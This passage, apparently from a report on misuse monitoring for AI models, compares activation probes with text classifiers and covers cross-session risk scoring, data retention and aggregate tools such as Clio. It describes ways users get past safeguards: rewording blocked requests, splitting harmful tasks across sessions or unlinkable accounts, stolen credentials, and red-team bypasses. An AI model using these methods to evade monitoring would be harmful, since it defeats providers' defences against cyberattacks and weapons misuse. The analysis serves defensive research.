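A more recent probe performs better on long sessions in which an AI agent writes code and runs commands. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built it for Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI, and describe it in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. The probe carries a small memory forward from token to token, so each score reflects earlier parts of the session as well as the latest token. An AI judge divided the sessions used for training and testing into *chunks*, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled most chunks harmful or harmless.

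The researchers used Kimi K3, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as a text monitor and compared it with the probe. They set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 5% of the benign sessions in a validation set, then ran both monitors on 6,282 new sessions. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks and Kimi K3 detected 72.7%.

The probe's lead is mostly in finding where in a session the harm occurs. When a harmful session counted as detected if the monitor flagged any part of it, the probe scored 94.1% and Kimi K3 92.6%. Locating the harm matters to a provider that wants to interrupt a break-in while it is happening, but much less to one that only needs to know which sessions to store. At a stricter setting, meant to flag at most 1% of benign sessions, the probe had a clearer lead on whole sessions too, detecting 80.2% against Kimi K3's 64.9%. The probe's detection of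 harmful chunks fell to 65.0%, but Kimi K3's fell much further, to 27.7%.

The chunk figures also slightly overstate the probe's advantage, because it flagged 10.8% of harmless chunks and Kimi K3 flagged only 7.2%. Most of the probe's extra flags fell on harmless chunks within harmful sessions, and when the researchers looked at these, many seemed to contain harm that the judge had missed. The probe still did much better on a measure that compares the monitors at equal false-positive rates. Kimi K3 was also at a disadvantage because it was a general-purpose model following instructions, while the probe was trained on over a million labelled chunks.

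On standalone requests, the text monitors did better when false positives had to be rare. In one test at the stricter setting, the probe detected 67.6% of harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of benign security questions, while the text monitor Kimi K3 detected 57.6% and flagged 0.13%. A provider that mainly handles short questions might reasonably prefer a text monitor if it can afford to run one.

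Even when the probe detects a harmful session, the provider may not be able to stop it in time. Of 2,828 harmful sessions, the probe raised its first flag before the first harmful chunk in 279, during it in 1,586 and after it was complete in 795 (28%). It missed the other 168. A flag raised after a harmful chunk is complete may be too late if the chunk was a command that deleted a database.

The probe also slowed the service a little. With 64 simultaneous users, it reduced Beam's output by 4.8% when it shared a processor with the model, and by 0.6% when it had its own.

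### Anthropic's classifiers for weapons

Anthropic's latest published system covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a single detailed answer could do great damage. It uses the cascade described above, with a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In a December 2025 trial on real traffic, the full system marked 0.05% of queries for refusal. Providers' terms omit such figures, so this is a rare indication of how much live traffic a classifier flags. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many of the marked queries were real misuse.

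The new system needs 3.5% of the computing power that the researchers' version of the 2025 system needs. The original 2025 system added about a quarter to the computing power needed to run the model. If the researchers' version adds the same share, the new system adds less than 1%.

Anthropic tested the system's robustness by paying people to attack it. In about 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability, meaning a method that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight. Testers of the 2025-style system had found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, a rate almost four times as high.

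A rate based on one vulnerability is very uncertain. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the new system would run from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts, which includes the old system's rate of 0.019. Paid testers may also miss what others find. They hadn't found a method that worked on all eight questions against an earlier version of the cascade either, but experts outside the programme found one with a lot of effort. The evidence that the new system uses less compute is much stronger than the evidence that it is harder to get past.

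### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a monitor with a high detection rate can produce mostly false flags when misuse is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are misuse, and a monitor detects 93% of misuse and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate use. These numbers are invented, but the two rates are close to those of Reflection AI's probe. The monitor flags 93 of the 100 misuse conversations and 49,995 of the 999,900 legitimate ones. Its precision is 93 / 50,088, or about 0.2%, so it flags about 538 legitimate conversations for each case of misuse it catches.

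Now add a second stage that keeps 90% of the true flags and only 1% of the false ones.

| | Misuse flagged | Legitimate use flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 93 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| After the second stage | about 84 | about 500 | 14% |

The second stage removes 99% of the false flags but also wrongly clears nine offenders. About six of every seven remaining flags are still wrong, so a flag is not proof of misuse.

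The calculation optimistically assumes that the two stages make independent errors, so that the second stage is as reliable on conversations the first one flagged as it is on others. Both stages may flag a security student's homework as an attack for the same reason. If the second stage kept 10% of the false flags instead of 1%, about 5,000 would remain and precision would fall to 1.6%. This is why it matters that Anthropic's probe and text classifier make different mistakes.

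Precision also depends heavily on the base rate of misuse, which no provider knows exactly. The same two stages would reach a precision of about 63% if there were 1,000 cases of misuse per million instead of 100, but less than 2% if there were only ten. A monitor could therefore work well on a service that attracts many criminals but produce almost nothing but false alarms on one built for schoolteachers.

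The 5% false-positive rate also doesn't apply to all traffic. Reflection AI's researchers chose difficult benign sessions for their validation set, many of them close to the line between attack and defence. At the same setting, the probe flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. It flagged about 19% of one outside company's benign sessions, although that sample was small. Buyers who are told a monitor has "a 5% false-positive rate" should ask what kind of users it was measured on.

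### Choosing the threshold

Lowering the threshold flags more misuse but also more legitimate conversations. If Reflection AI's test results held for the same million hypothetical conversations, the probe would flag about 80 of the 100 cases of misuse and 9,800 legitimate conversations at the strict setting. At the looser setting, it would flag 94 cases and 54,400 legitimate conversations, which is about 3,200 more false positives for each additional case of misuse flagged. With the lower false-positive rates from ordinary coding sessions, there would be about 340 more for each additional case.

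The better setting depends on what happens after a conversation is flagged. Sending 3,200 conversations to another automated check may be worthwhile if it catches one serious attack. Blocking 3,200 people or keeping their chats for two years would be hard to justify for most offences, and no review team could read that many conversations for every offender it found. A provider can set separate thresholds for escalating, storing and blocking, so that more intrusive steps require a higher score.

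When choosing a threshold, Google's researchers gave a weight of 50 to false flags on ordinary prompts, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false flags on legitimate security questions. They chose these weights because real attacks are very rare and they considered it acceptable to flag some security questions by mistake. As a result, their selected probe flagged legitimate security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary coding prompts. Probes can create a similar problem in other fields. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probes flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

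An average false-positive rate therefore doesn't show which users are wrongly flagged most often. A rate of 0.7% seems harmless to someone who asks about cooking and programming. But a penetration tester who asks fifty legitimate security questions a day, each with a 6.7% chance of a false flag, would expect more than three false flags daily. If the provider also treats repeated flags as a sign of abuse, people who defend computer systems may be among the first to lose access.

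### When misuse or the model changes

Test results are most reliable for the kinds of misuse the test includes. Reflection AI trained its probe on one policy, covering cyberattacks, and says that extending it to biological weapons would require new data, a clear policy and separate tests. The probe's 93.1% result is not evidence that it could detect fraud or stalking.

Even within one subject, a probe can perform worse on deployment data than on artificial tests. At the strict setting, the probe detected 92.1% of harmful sessions from Reflection AI's artificial tests but only 72.7% of those from deployment data. The looser setting narrowed the gap, detecting 97.8% and 92.5% respectively, but it produced more false flags. A company that tested only on artificial sessions would have overestimated the strict setting's detection rate by about 19 percentage points.

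Defences are harder to test against users who adapt. When Reflection AI replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam, the estimated share of all attempts that both succeeded and went unflagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, replaying recorded attacks doesn't test what happens when attackers change tactics after being caught. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adjust to the defence.

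Providers respond to new bypass techniques by retraining their classifiers. In July 2026 Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 with a new classifier for a bypass technique that had led to US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. This is a good repair, but the figure applies to a known technique and is little evidence of how the classifier will handle the next one. A classifier's performance over a year depends on how quickly the provider notices new techniques, as well as on its score at release.

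A text classifier can read the output of any model, but a probe's weights fit the activations of one particular version, so a model update may make the probe less reliable. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that researchers usually test probes on the same model they developed them for, and have not systematically checked whether old probes stay reliable after routine updates. A provider that updates its models every few weeks should retest its probes each time and retrain them if necessary. Only an organisation with access to the model's activations can run a probe, so a business customer that wants its own monitor generally has to rely on text.

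### What a score cannot recover

Adjusting the threshold does not help when each request looks innocent. A threshold low enough to flag a phishing scheme's polite messages about parcels would also flag courier firms' messages. To detect misuse spread over many requests, the provider has to compare them.

If a provider deletes text, it can't later search it for misuse that its classifier missed. Suppose a monitor catches 80 of 100 offenders this month and an improved version would have caught 14 more. The provider can find those 14 only if it still has the text. Probes can also be run on old text, because passing it through the model again reproduces the activations. Reflection AI trained its probe on recorded sessions this way.

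Stored text also helps providers improve their classifiers. Reflection AI's probe was still becoming more accurate at a million labelled chunks, and more than half of its training conversations came from deployment data. A provider that keeps only flagged text has few examples of what its classifier missed. User reports, bought data and artificial attacks can fill some of that gap, and summaries of many conversations may point to classifier errors. But a classifier trained mainly on its own flags will tend to keep missing the same kinds of misuse.

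## Connecting requests across time and accounts

When OpenAI previewed its new monitoring system in August 2026, Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, gave reporters an example of what checks on single requests can miss. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes her describing someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A network administrator could have good reasons to ask any of these questions, so a classifier that scores each conversation alone would probably not flag them. The same person asking all of them within a week looks more like preparation for a break-in, although that person may still be an administrator.

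To notice the combination, a provider has to keep some information from the earlier conversation and link it to the later one, which is often harder.

### Misuse spread over several requests

Someone who keeps rewording a forbidden request until the model answers leaves a record of blocked attempts. Suppose a classifier blocks each attempt independently with a probability of 90%. A person who makes 20 attempts then has a probability of 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, of getting at least one answer. If the provider suspends the account at the third block, the probability falls to 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27%. The provider only has to count each account's blocks, but the count starts again if the person opens a new account.

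A user can also split a harmful task into parts that look harmless. This weakens the model's own refusals as well as the monitoring, as Isak and Dressman (2026) found in *Magnet*. They gave nine models two harmful tasks, in 1,080 runs, and counted a run as successful if the models supplied at least half of what the task required. The success rate was 18.7% when a single prompt contained the whole task, 26% when the parts came in sequence in one conversation, and 37.4% when each part had its own session. Splitting made little difference for two of the models.

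Groups can divide a harmful task among several accounts. OpenAI says its existing checks on single interactions may miss such coordination, as well as threats disguised as routine research. Coordination is hard to tell apart from ordinary business use because employees of one company also send similar requests from many accounts.

Stolen credentials are a different problem because the account holder is a victim. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent misuse attempts involved credentials stolen from business customers, and argues that these thefts are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. For example, an accounting firm's key might be used only to summarise invoices for months, then suddenly to generate code that scans networks. A security company could send the same requests without arousing suspicion,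 so monitoring should compare an account's activity with its own past. The right response is probably to warn the accounting firm and replace its key.

### From separate sessions to a risk score

A monitor for these patterns typically uses a *rolling window*, in which the provider stores each session for a set period and then deletes it. For each new session, the monitor looks up earlier sessions that seem to come from the same user or group. The account or API key is the simplest link. Payment details, device fingerprints, internet addresses and similar wording can connect different accounts. The monitor then updates a risk score for the linked sessions and flags them if the score passes a threshold.

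One way to compute the score is with Bayes' rule, which updates a probability as evidence arrives. If the sessions are independent,

odds of misuse after n sessions = prior odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

where each L is the number of times more likely a session is under misuse than under legitimate use. Odds of 2 to 1 correspond to a probability of two thirds.

Suppose the prior odds of misuse on a service are 1 to 10,000, and each of a user's sessions is three times as likely under misuse as under legitimate use. One session raises the probability of misuse to about 0.03%, below any sensible threshold for flagging. After nine sessions, the odds are 3^9 / 10,000, or about 1.97 to 1, so the probability is about 66%. If the user spreads the same nine sessions evenly over three accounts that the provider can't link, each account reaches odds of only 27 / 10,000, a probability of about 0.3%, and the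 provider may have nothing to flag even if it has stored all nine sessions in full.

Even the 66% figure depends on each session being independent evidence. A penetration tester's job explains all of their suspicious-looking sessions, so after the first few, the rest add little. If the nine sessions provided only as much evidence as four independent ones, the probability would be about 0.8%, and a monitor that treated all nine as independent would badly overstate the risk.

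Wrong links also cause false flags. Suppose nine employees share an office internet address, and each has one mildly suspicious session. A monitor that treats them as one user will assign that user a 66% probability of misuse. Looser linking catches more coordinated groups but also wrongly flags more people who happen to share a network, an employer or a subject.

### Experiments with longer histories

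Reading earlier messages helps a monitor detect misuse even within one conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on 582 simulated conversations in which a user splits a harmful task into between three and thirteen requests to an AI agent, and on 583 harmless ones. With thresholds set to flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations, a monitor that read only the agent's current message detected 78% of the harmful ones, while a monitor that read everything up to that point detected 96%.

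The monitor given more than one message at a time had worse timing. At best, it raised its first flag between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task in 17% of harmful conversations, compared with 33% for the monitor given single messages. Most of the mistimed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early flag is fine if it only leads the provider to keep watching, but not if it leads the provider to cut off the user. A false-positive rate of 10% would also be unworkable on live traffic.

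Isak and Dressman tested misuse detection across separate sessions, using 336 scenarios. A detector that judged each session alone had a detection rate of 44.6%. A second detector, which picked the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions and judged them together, reached 72.0%. Their own detector, Magnet, reached 75.0%. For each session, a language model marks which items on an expert-written list of harmful capabilities the assistant supplied. Magnet adds these marks to the user's record and flags the user once the record covers a large enough share of the items needed for one kind of attack.

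The gain from 44.6% to more than 70% is large, but the two detectors that used history differ by only three points. Precision was 96.2% for the detector that judged each session on its own and 94.5% for the one that picked messages. Both figures would be far lower on real traffic, where misuse is much rarer than in a test set.

The choice of which past requests to keep also affects how well a monitor detects misuse. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of memory on simulated users with between 10 and 400 past requests. A rolling window of recent requests worked well when about half of a user's requests were harmful, but poorly when harmful requests were rare, because earlier ones had dropped out of the window. Keeping each user's 30 most suspicious requests, whatever their age, worked better. With this memory, the AUC (0.5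 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking of users) of a large general-purpose model rose from 0.71 to 0.86, but that of a smaller safety classifier rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Both still produced many more false positives when harmful requests were a small share of the total.

A monitor can do worse with all the text than with part of it. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026), who works for the security company Intrinsec AI, tested one Claude model on the same 54 scenarios in three formats: each session separately, the full log in one piece, and 50 messages selected by another program. Azarafrooz then repeated the test after rewriting many of the attacks so that each session looked harmless on its own.

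| What the model read | Original attacks detected | Rewritten attacks detected | False alarms on ordinary legitimate use | False alarms on suspicious-looking legitimate use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The model seems to have missed attacks because it overlooked the few important messages among many harmless ones. The full log fitted easily into its context window, so no text was missing. With only 26 attacks, some of the gap between 13 and 19 could be chance, and a better prompt might help the model with the full log. Still, the result suggests that having more text doesn't automatically help a provider detect more misuse.

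### When accounts have no visible link

Most of these tests assume that the provider knows which sessions belong to one user. Davis Brown's later work drops that assumption. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that links requests by their content, whichever account they come from. It works in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor scores the new request together with its conversation so far.
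2. A program turns the text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The system compares this embedding with the average of each existing group of requests. It adds the request to the closest group, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. If the request looks fairly suspicious, or its group has collected enough suspicious material from several sessions, a language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to refuse it.

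Comparing each request with group averages takes much less computation than comparing it with every stored conversation, and the computationally intensive last step rarely runs. As a result, about 99% of traffic had almost no extra delay.

The researchers tested the monitor on cyberattacks that an AI system had divided among many accounts. An ordinary monitor detected these only a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack. The new monitor detected them about 30% earlier. It also caught people who tried to get around the model's refusals in more ordinary ways, because they reused similar attempts on several accounts. However, its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. The main tests used 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, while a real service could easily have 10,000.

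Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They took 91 harmful programming tasks that models refuse and split each into parts that models will help with. They then collected 11,393 legitimate requests for the same pieces of functionality. They counted a monitor as usable only if it blocked at most 1% of these legitimate requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic. On kinds of task that were new to the monitors, every usable monitor let at least 99% of the split tasks through. The researchers' adaptation of Brown's grouping method blocked essentially nothing.

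Better classifiers wouldn't solve this. Sun and colleagues proved that if the accounts reveal nothing about who will combine the answers, then even an ideal monitor can't push the success rate of the task it protects least below

1 − B/D

B is the number of legitimate lookalikes that the monitor may block. Each task has a part with the fewest lookalikes, and D is the sum of those lowest counts over all tasks. In the researchers' data, D is 1,998, so the monitor would have to block that many legitimate requests, or 17.5% of them, to stop every task. A 1% limit allows it to block about 114, so at least one task still succeeds about 94% of the time.

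The limit disappears if the monitor can identify who receives each answer, because it could then withhold only the last missing part of each task and block no legitimate user. Even partial identification helps. When legitimate customers returned under stable, recognisable accounts, an ideal monitor could stop every task while blocking only about 0.8% of the lookalikes, though repeated attempts removed most of this protection.

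The two results differ largely because the tests used different legitimate traffic. Brown and colleagues hid the attacks among ordinary coding and web tasks, while Sun and colleagues used legitimate requests that matched the harmful ones as closely as possible. Real traffic contains both kinds. Grouping by content should work best for unusual requests that few legitimate customers make, and worst for routine programming.

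For routine requests, a provider may gain more from making accounts harder to create and easier to link than from storing more text. Sun and colleagues suggest payment checks, reputation and privacy-preserving credentials, among other measures. Brown and colleagues (2025) point out that opening many accounts takes time and money and can leave detectable traces. But stronger identity checks would keep out some legitimate users, including people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

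### Full text, scores and summaries

A provider doesn't always need stored text to connect sessions. In the invented example, it could score each of the nine sessions on arrival, delete the text and keep one running number for the account, which would still reach 66%. Scores fail when a session is suspicious only in combination with another. In OpenAI's example, the question about remote access means little unless the monitor has access to the earlier question about the software weakness, and a score of "harmless" doesn't record what either question was.

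Magnet needs only a structured summary of each session, a row of yes-or-no marks, and it detected slightly more than the method that kept 20 messages of actual text. But experts have to decide in advance what to record. If they later think of a new kind of attack, they can't fill in the marks for sessions that the provider has already deleted. Isak and Dressman tested only two kinds of harm, so a list that covered everything in a usage policy might work less well.

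Keeping selected messages preserves details that nobody thought to list, but the selection depends on what looked suspicious at the time. Only the full text lets the provider reanalyze everything with a new method. The table gives the smallest record that might reveal each pattern and what the provider loses by keeping only that.

| Pattern | Smallest useful record | What the provider loses without the text |
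|---|---|---|
| Repeated probing | Number of flags and refusals per account | Attempts that raised no flag |
| Split task | A list of what each session supplied | Combinations that nobody listed in advance |
| Coordinated accounts | Embeddings, payment details and times of use | The ability to check whether similar requests served one plan |
| Stolen credentials | Usual subjects, volume, times and locations | Details of what the thief asked for and received |

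The full text of conversations is most useful after a user has been flagged. At a probability of 66%, about one in three users with the same record is legitimate, and a reviewer can't identify those users from the probability alone. The conversations may mention a client, a contract or a course assignment that clears the user. They may also reveal an attacker's targets, whom the provider can then warn. Deleting the text early protects the privacy of legitimate users but can make it harder for those wrongly flagged to show that they did nothing wrong.

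The experiments support keeping some history, but they don't show that a provider must keep every conversation in full. The best results came from keeping 50 selected messages in one test and no text in another. These methods still require reading everything once, as it arrives.

### Campaigns that providers have found

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude Code, its coding agent, against about thirty targets. Azarafrooz cites an estimate that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the intrusion. The attackers had split the work into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. According to the 2026 paper by Brown and colleagues, Anthropic identified the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions, so stored history was important. It is less clear what prompted the investigation, which could have been a flag on a single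 request or a tip. Anthropic also didn't specify how the attackers had spread their activity over accounts, so the case doesn't show whether a history of each account would have been enough.

OpenAI reported in 2025 on people who used its models at every step of applying for jobs under false pretences, from cover letters to interview answers. Each request would have been normal coming from an honest applicant. Brown and colleagues (2025) argue that OpenAI had to compare many users' requests to recognise the scheme. That is plausible, but OpenAI may have first learned of the scheme from an employer's tip.

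The same paper discusses a man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT, among other things, how fast certain ammunition travels and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. The public learned of these questions after the explosion. A monitor that connected them might have raised his risk score, but a few such questions would probably have left it far below any reasonable threshold, because hunters and holidaymakers ask similar things.

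These cases confirm that serious misuse can consist of requests that look harmless individually. They are much weaker evidence about the value of storing past requests, because an investigator who already has a suspect will use whatever history exists. Providers could make their threat reports more informative by stating, for each campaign, whether the first clue was a flag on one request, a pattern in stored data or a tip, and how old the earliest useful record was.

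### The case for keeping 30 days

Anthropic and OpenAI agree that checking each request on its own is not enough for their strongest models. They disagree more about who should hold and read the logs than about whether to connect requests.

In an August 2026 risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the 30-day storage rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. Its decision to impose the rule anyway suggests that the company believes its own argument, but doesn't show how much misuse the rule catches.

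Neither Anthropic's explanations of the rule nor OpenAI's preview of its system gives a figure for how much stored history adds to detection. The experiments make it likely that some history is much better than none, but they measure history in messages or sessions rather than days, so they don't show whether 30 days is much better than seven.

A provider that already stores 30 days of traffic could measure how much the longer window helps by running the same monitor with windows of one, seven and 30 days and counting the confirmed cases each finds. If the counts were 60, 78 and 80, most customers would reasonably ask why the provider needs the extra 23 days. If they were 20, 35 and 80, 30-day retention would be much easier to defend. Offenders would learn little from the published totals that they couldn't already guess from the length of the window.

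Any fixed window is less useful against slow campaigns. If the user in the invented example holds one session every ten days, a 30-day window contains only about three sessions, and the probability stays near 0.3%. That is no better than when the sessions are split over three accounts. A running score kept after the conversations are deleted would still reach 66% on the ninth session, 80 days after the first. But the provider would also hold a record of suspicion about many legitimate users for months, without the conversations that might explain it. Giving old evidence less weight over time is one compromise, but it again favours patient offenders.

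Storing sessions for longer doesn't help if the user moves to another provider. If a user splits nine sessions equally among three companies, each company is left with the same 0.3%, however long it keeps them. Isak and Dressman note that sending each part of a task to a different model may be more effective than the attacks they tested. If someone does part of the work with an open model on their own computer, no provider has a log of that part.

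Providers could recover some of this coverage by sharing information about suspicious accounts, as banks do in some fraud cases. They would have to agree on what counts as suspicious and on which identifiers to exchange. If one provider flagged a legitimate user by mistake, sharing could spread the error to other providers.

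## Finding misuse in summaries of many conversations

Cross-request monitoring usually starts from a suspicious user or request, while aggregate analysis starts from a large sample of traffic, so it can find misuse that nobody has trained a classifier to detect. The best-documented tool of this kind is Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), since renamed Anthropic Insights.

### How Clio works

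Clio turns conversations into a list of topics in six steps:

1. A small Claude model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other personal details.
2. A program converts each answer into an embedding and groups similar ones into *clusters*.
3. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
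4. A larger Claude model reads a sample of 50 summaries from each remaining cluster, along with 50 similar ones from outside it, and writes a title and a short description.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster whose description contains private information.
6. Claude arranges the clusters into broader categories.

An analyst then sees a map or tree of cluster titles, with the size of each cluster and details such as the languages people used. For example, a request for a caption for a video about small businesses falls under "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics". The analyst can't open the conversation itself. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so a provider can afford to run such a tool often.

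### Tests of accuracy and privacy

To test accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy was lower, at 84%, on artificial conversations about harmful subjects, which matter most for monitoring. The researchers attributed part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which also made the test conversations less realistic. Staff who checked 200 real conversations judged 96% of the summaries accurate.

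A model rated text for privacy from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of 5,000 raw conversations were rated 1 or 2, which counted as containing private information. The figure fell to about 1.5% for summaries of single conversations and to zero for cluster descriptions. The rating model was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples. These are good results for ordinary use, but nobody in this test was trying to extract information.

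The published findings cover only the Free and Pro versions of Claude and exclude all business customers, so they are a poor guide to misuse through the API, where customers can automate requests on a large scale.

### Clio's three safety uses

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it still analyses conversations in aggregate but removes several of these protections. According to Tamkin and colleagues, safety runs have no minimum cluster size and no final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts.

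Anthropic has used these runs to find coordinated abuse. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts belonged to an automated spam network, which Anthropic removed. Clio also exposed a group of accounts that used an identical complex prompt for sexual role-play, and several that were reselling access to Claude. Because Clio groups requests by meaning, it found some cases that a simple search for repeated text would have missed.

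The second use is watching for problems nobody predicted. Anthropic ran Clio after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, and again before that year's US elections. For the elections, a model selected conversations related to US politics, and staff then looked through the clusters. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign work that its policy prohibits, such as writing campaign material.

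Clio can also find errors in Anthropic's classifiers. A model rated how concerning each conversation was, and the researchers compared the average rating of each cluster with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly matched, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they differed, the classifiers had often wrongly flagged job seekers' CVs, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They had also missed sexually explicit text when a user asked for a translation. This method takes few resources and can find whole categories of error, including missed misuse. However, it uses one model's ratings as the reference, so it can't reveal mistakes that the rating model and the classifiers share.

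These cases show that Clio can find some large-scale abuse, but not how reliably. Tamkin and colleagues don't say how many suspicious clusters turned out to be innocent, or how much known abuse Clio failed to group together.

### How providers use such tools now

By 2026, Anthropic was also using the tool for outside research. In a pilot it described in August, teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. The teams received only cluster descriptions and counts. Before sharing these, Anthropic withheld or edited fewer than 5% of the clusters, including those that described how users got around its safeguards. When such a study finds violations of Anthropic's policies, the company passes the aggregated data to its Safeguards team.

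Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns against using cluster sizes to measure how common a harm is. The instructions for naming clusters slightly favour titles that clearly describe harmful behaviour, so a title may sound worse than most of the conversations under it. If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even when there is none. Clusters also differ between runs on the same data. A cluster called "plan phishing campaigns" is a good reason to investigate, but Anthropic recommends classifiers with fixed categories for estimating how common phishing is.

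OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have built comparable systems to study how people use their products. OpenAI's system assigns conversations to fixed categories, and the company publishes only results that cover at least 100 users.

### Summaries of summaries

*Hierarchical summarisation* usually covers one user in detail, whereas Clio covers many users broadly. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described the method in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* in February 2025, after Anthropic had used it to monitor Claude's new ability to operate computers.

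A model first summarizes each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens. The summary records what the user seemed to want and what happened as a result. Hundreds of summaries this short fit into a single prompt. A model then reads all of one user's summaries together, describes the overall pattern, assigns a level of harm and cites the interactions that support its conclusion.

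Suppose a customer has Claude click a button on a website. This could be a test of the site, and a summary of that one interaction gives little reason to doubt it. But an overview of 400 summaries might show 400 clicks on advertisements from different profiles, which looks much more like ad fraud. If a reviewer agrees that the overview looks suspicious, they read the interactions it cites and a random sample of others. The random sample gives some protection in case the model cited only the worst examples.

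The summariser can also flag harms that its instructions don't specifically mention. Anthropic's summariser, for example, flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

Staff rated 96% of the first-stage summaries accurate enough to judge harm, and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues also measured precision and recall for the reports on whole users, which would be better measures of the system's value, but they published neither figure. They report that the most harmful behaviour they found, excluding that of known testers, was limited advertising spam on online marketplaces.

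Anthropic applies the same access rules to these summaries as to the original text because the summaries give users much less privacy than Clio's research version does.

### Why aggregates miss a lone attacker

A minimum cluster size protects privacy by hiding anything that only a few people do, but this can also hide serious misuse, which often involves only a few people.

Suppose a provider analyses 1,000,000 conversations and drops clusters with fewer than 100 conversations or fewer than 50 accounts. These numbers are invented because Anthropic doesn't publish its minimums.

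| Misuse in the sample | Conversations | Accounts | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam network | 900 | 60 | A cluster about spam |
| Extortion group | 900 | 3 | Nothing, because there are too few accounts |
| Lone attacker | 12 | 1 | Nothing, or a harmless-looking larger cluster |

Removing the minimum, as Anthropic does in safety runs, would reveal the extortion group but might not reveal the lone attacker. The attacker's 12 conversations could easily end up in a cluster with 1,188 legitimate questions about network security. If the model that names the cluster reads 50 of the 1,200 summaries at random, it has only about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the attacker's. Even if it does, the title would probably still be something like "answer network security questions", because it is supposed to describe most of the cluster.

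Sampling makes this worse. If the million conversations were a 1% sample of a month's traffic, someone who held 12 conversations that month would have about an 89% chance (0.99^12) of being left out. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

A provider can improve the odds by filtering first, as Anthropic did for the elections. If a classifier narrows the million conversations to 5,000 suspicious ones, the attacker's 12 are much more likely to form a visible group. But this only works if the classifier flags them, and one of the main reasons to use aggregates was to find what classifiers miss.

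### Can a summary reveal a person?

Clio's descriptions are general, but a model has to read every conversation in the sample to produce them. Much of the privacy protection depends on whether models follow an instruction to omit personal details. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested this in *CLIOPATRA*, using their own copy of Clio and 100 artificial medical conversations. With Claude models, the summaries of single conversations still gave the patient's gender in 53% of cases, the disease in 49% and the age in 22%. This isn't simply a failure to follow the instructions, which mention names and addresses but not diseases. However, a few ordinary details can identify someone when combined.

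The researchers then simulated an outsider who knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations to the pool. This outsider could confidently name the disease of 17 of the 100 patients from the published cluster descriptions, and was right every time. In a separate test where the outsider knew five symptoms, the share fell from 26% in a pool of about 1,000 conversations to 2% in a pool of 100,000. Across four families of models, all 163 cluster descriptions that had revealed a disease passed the final privacy check, and more than half received the best possible score.

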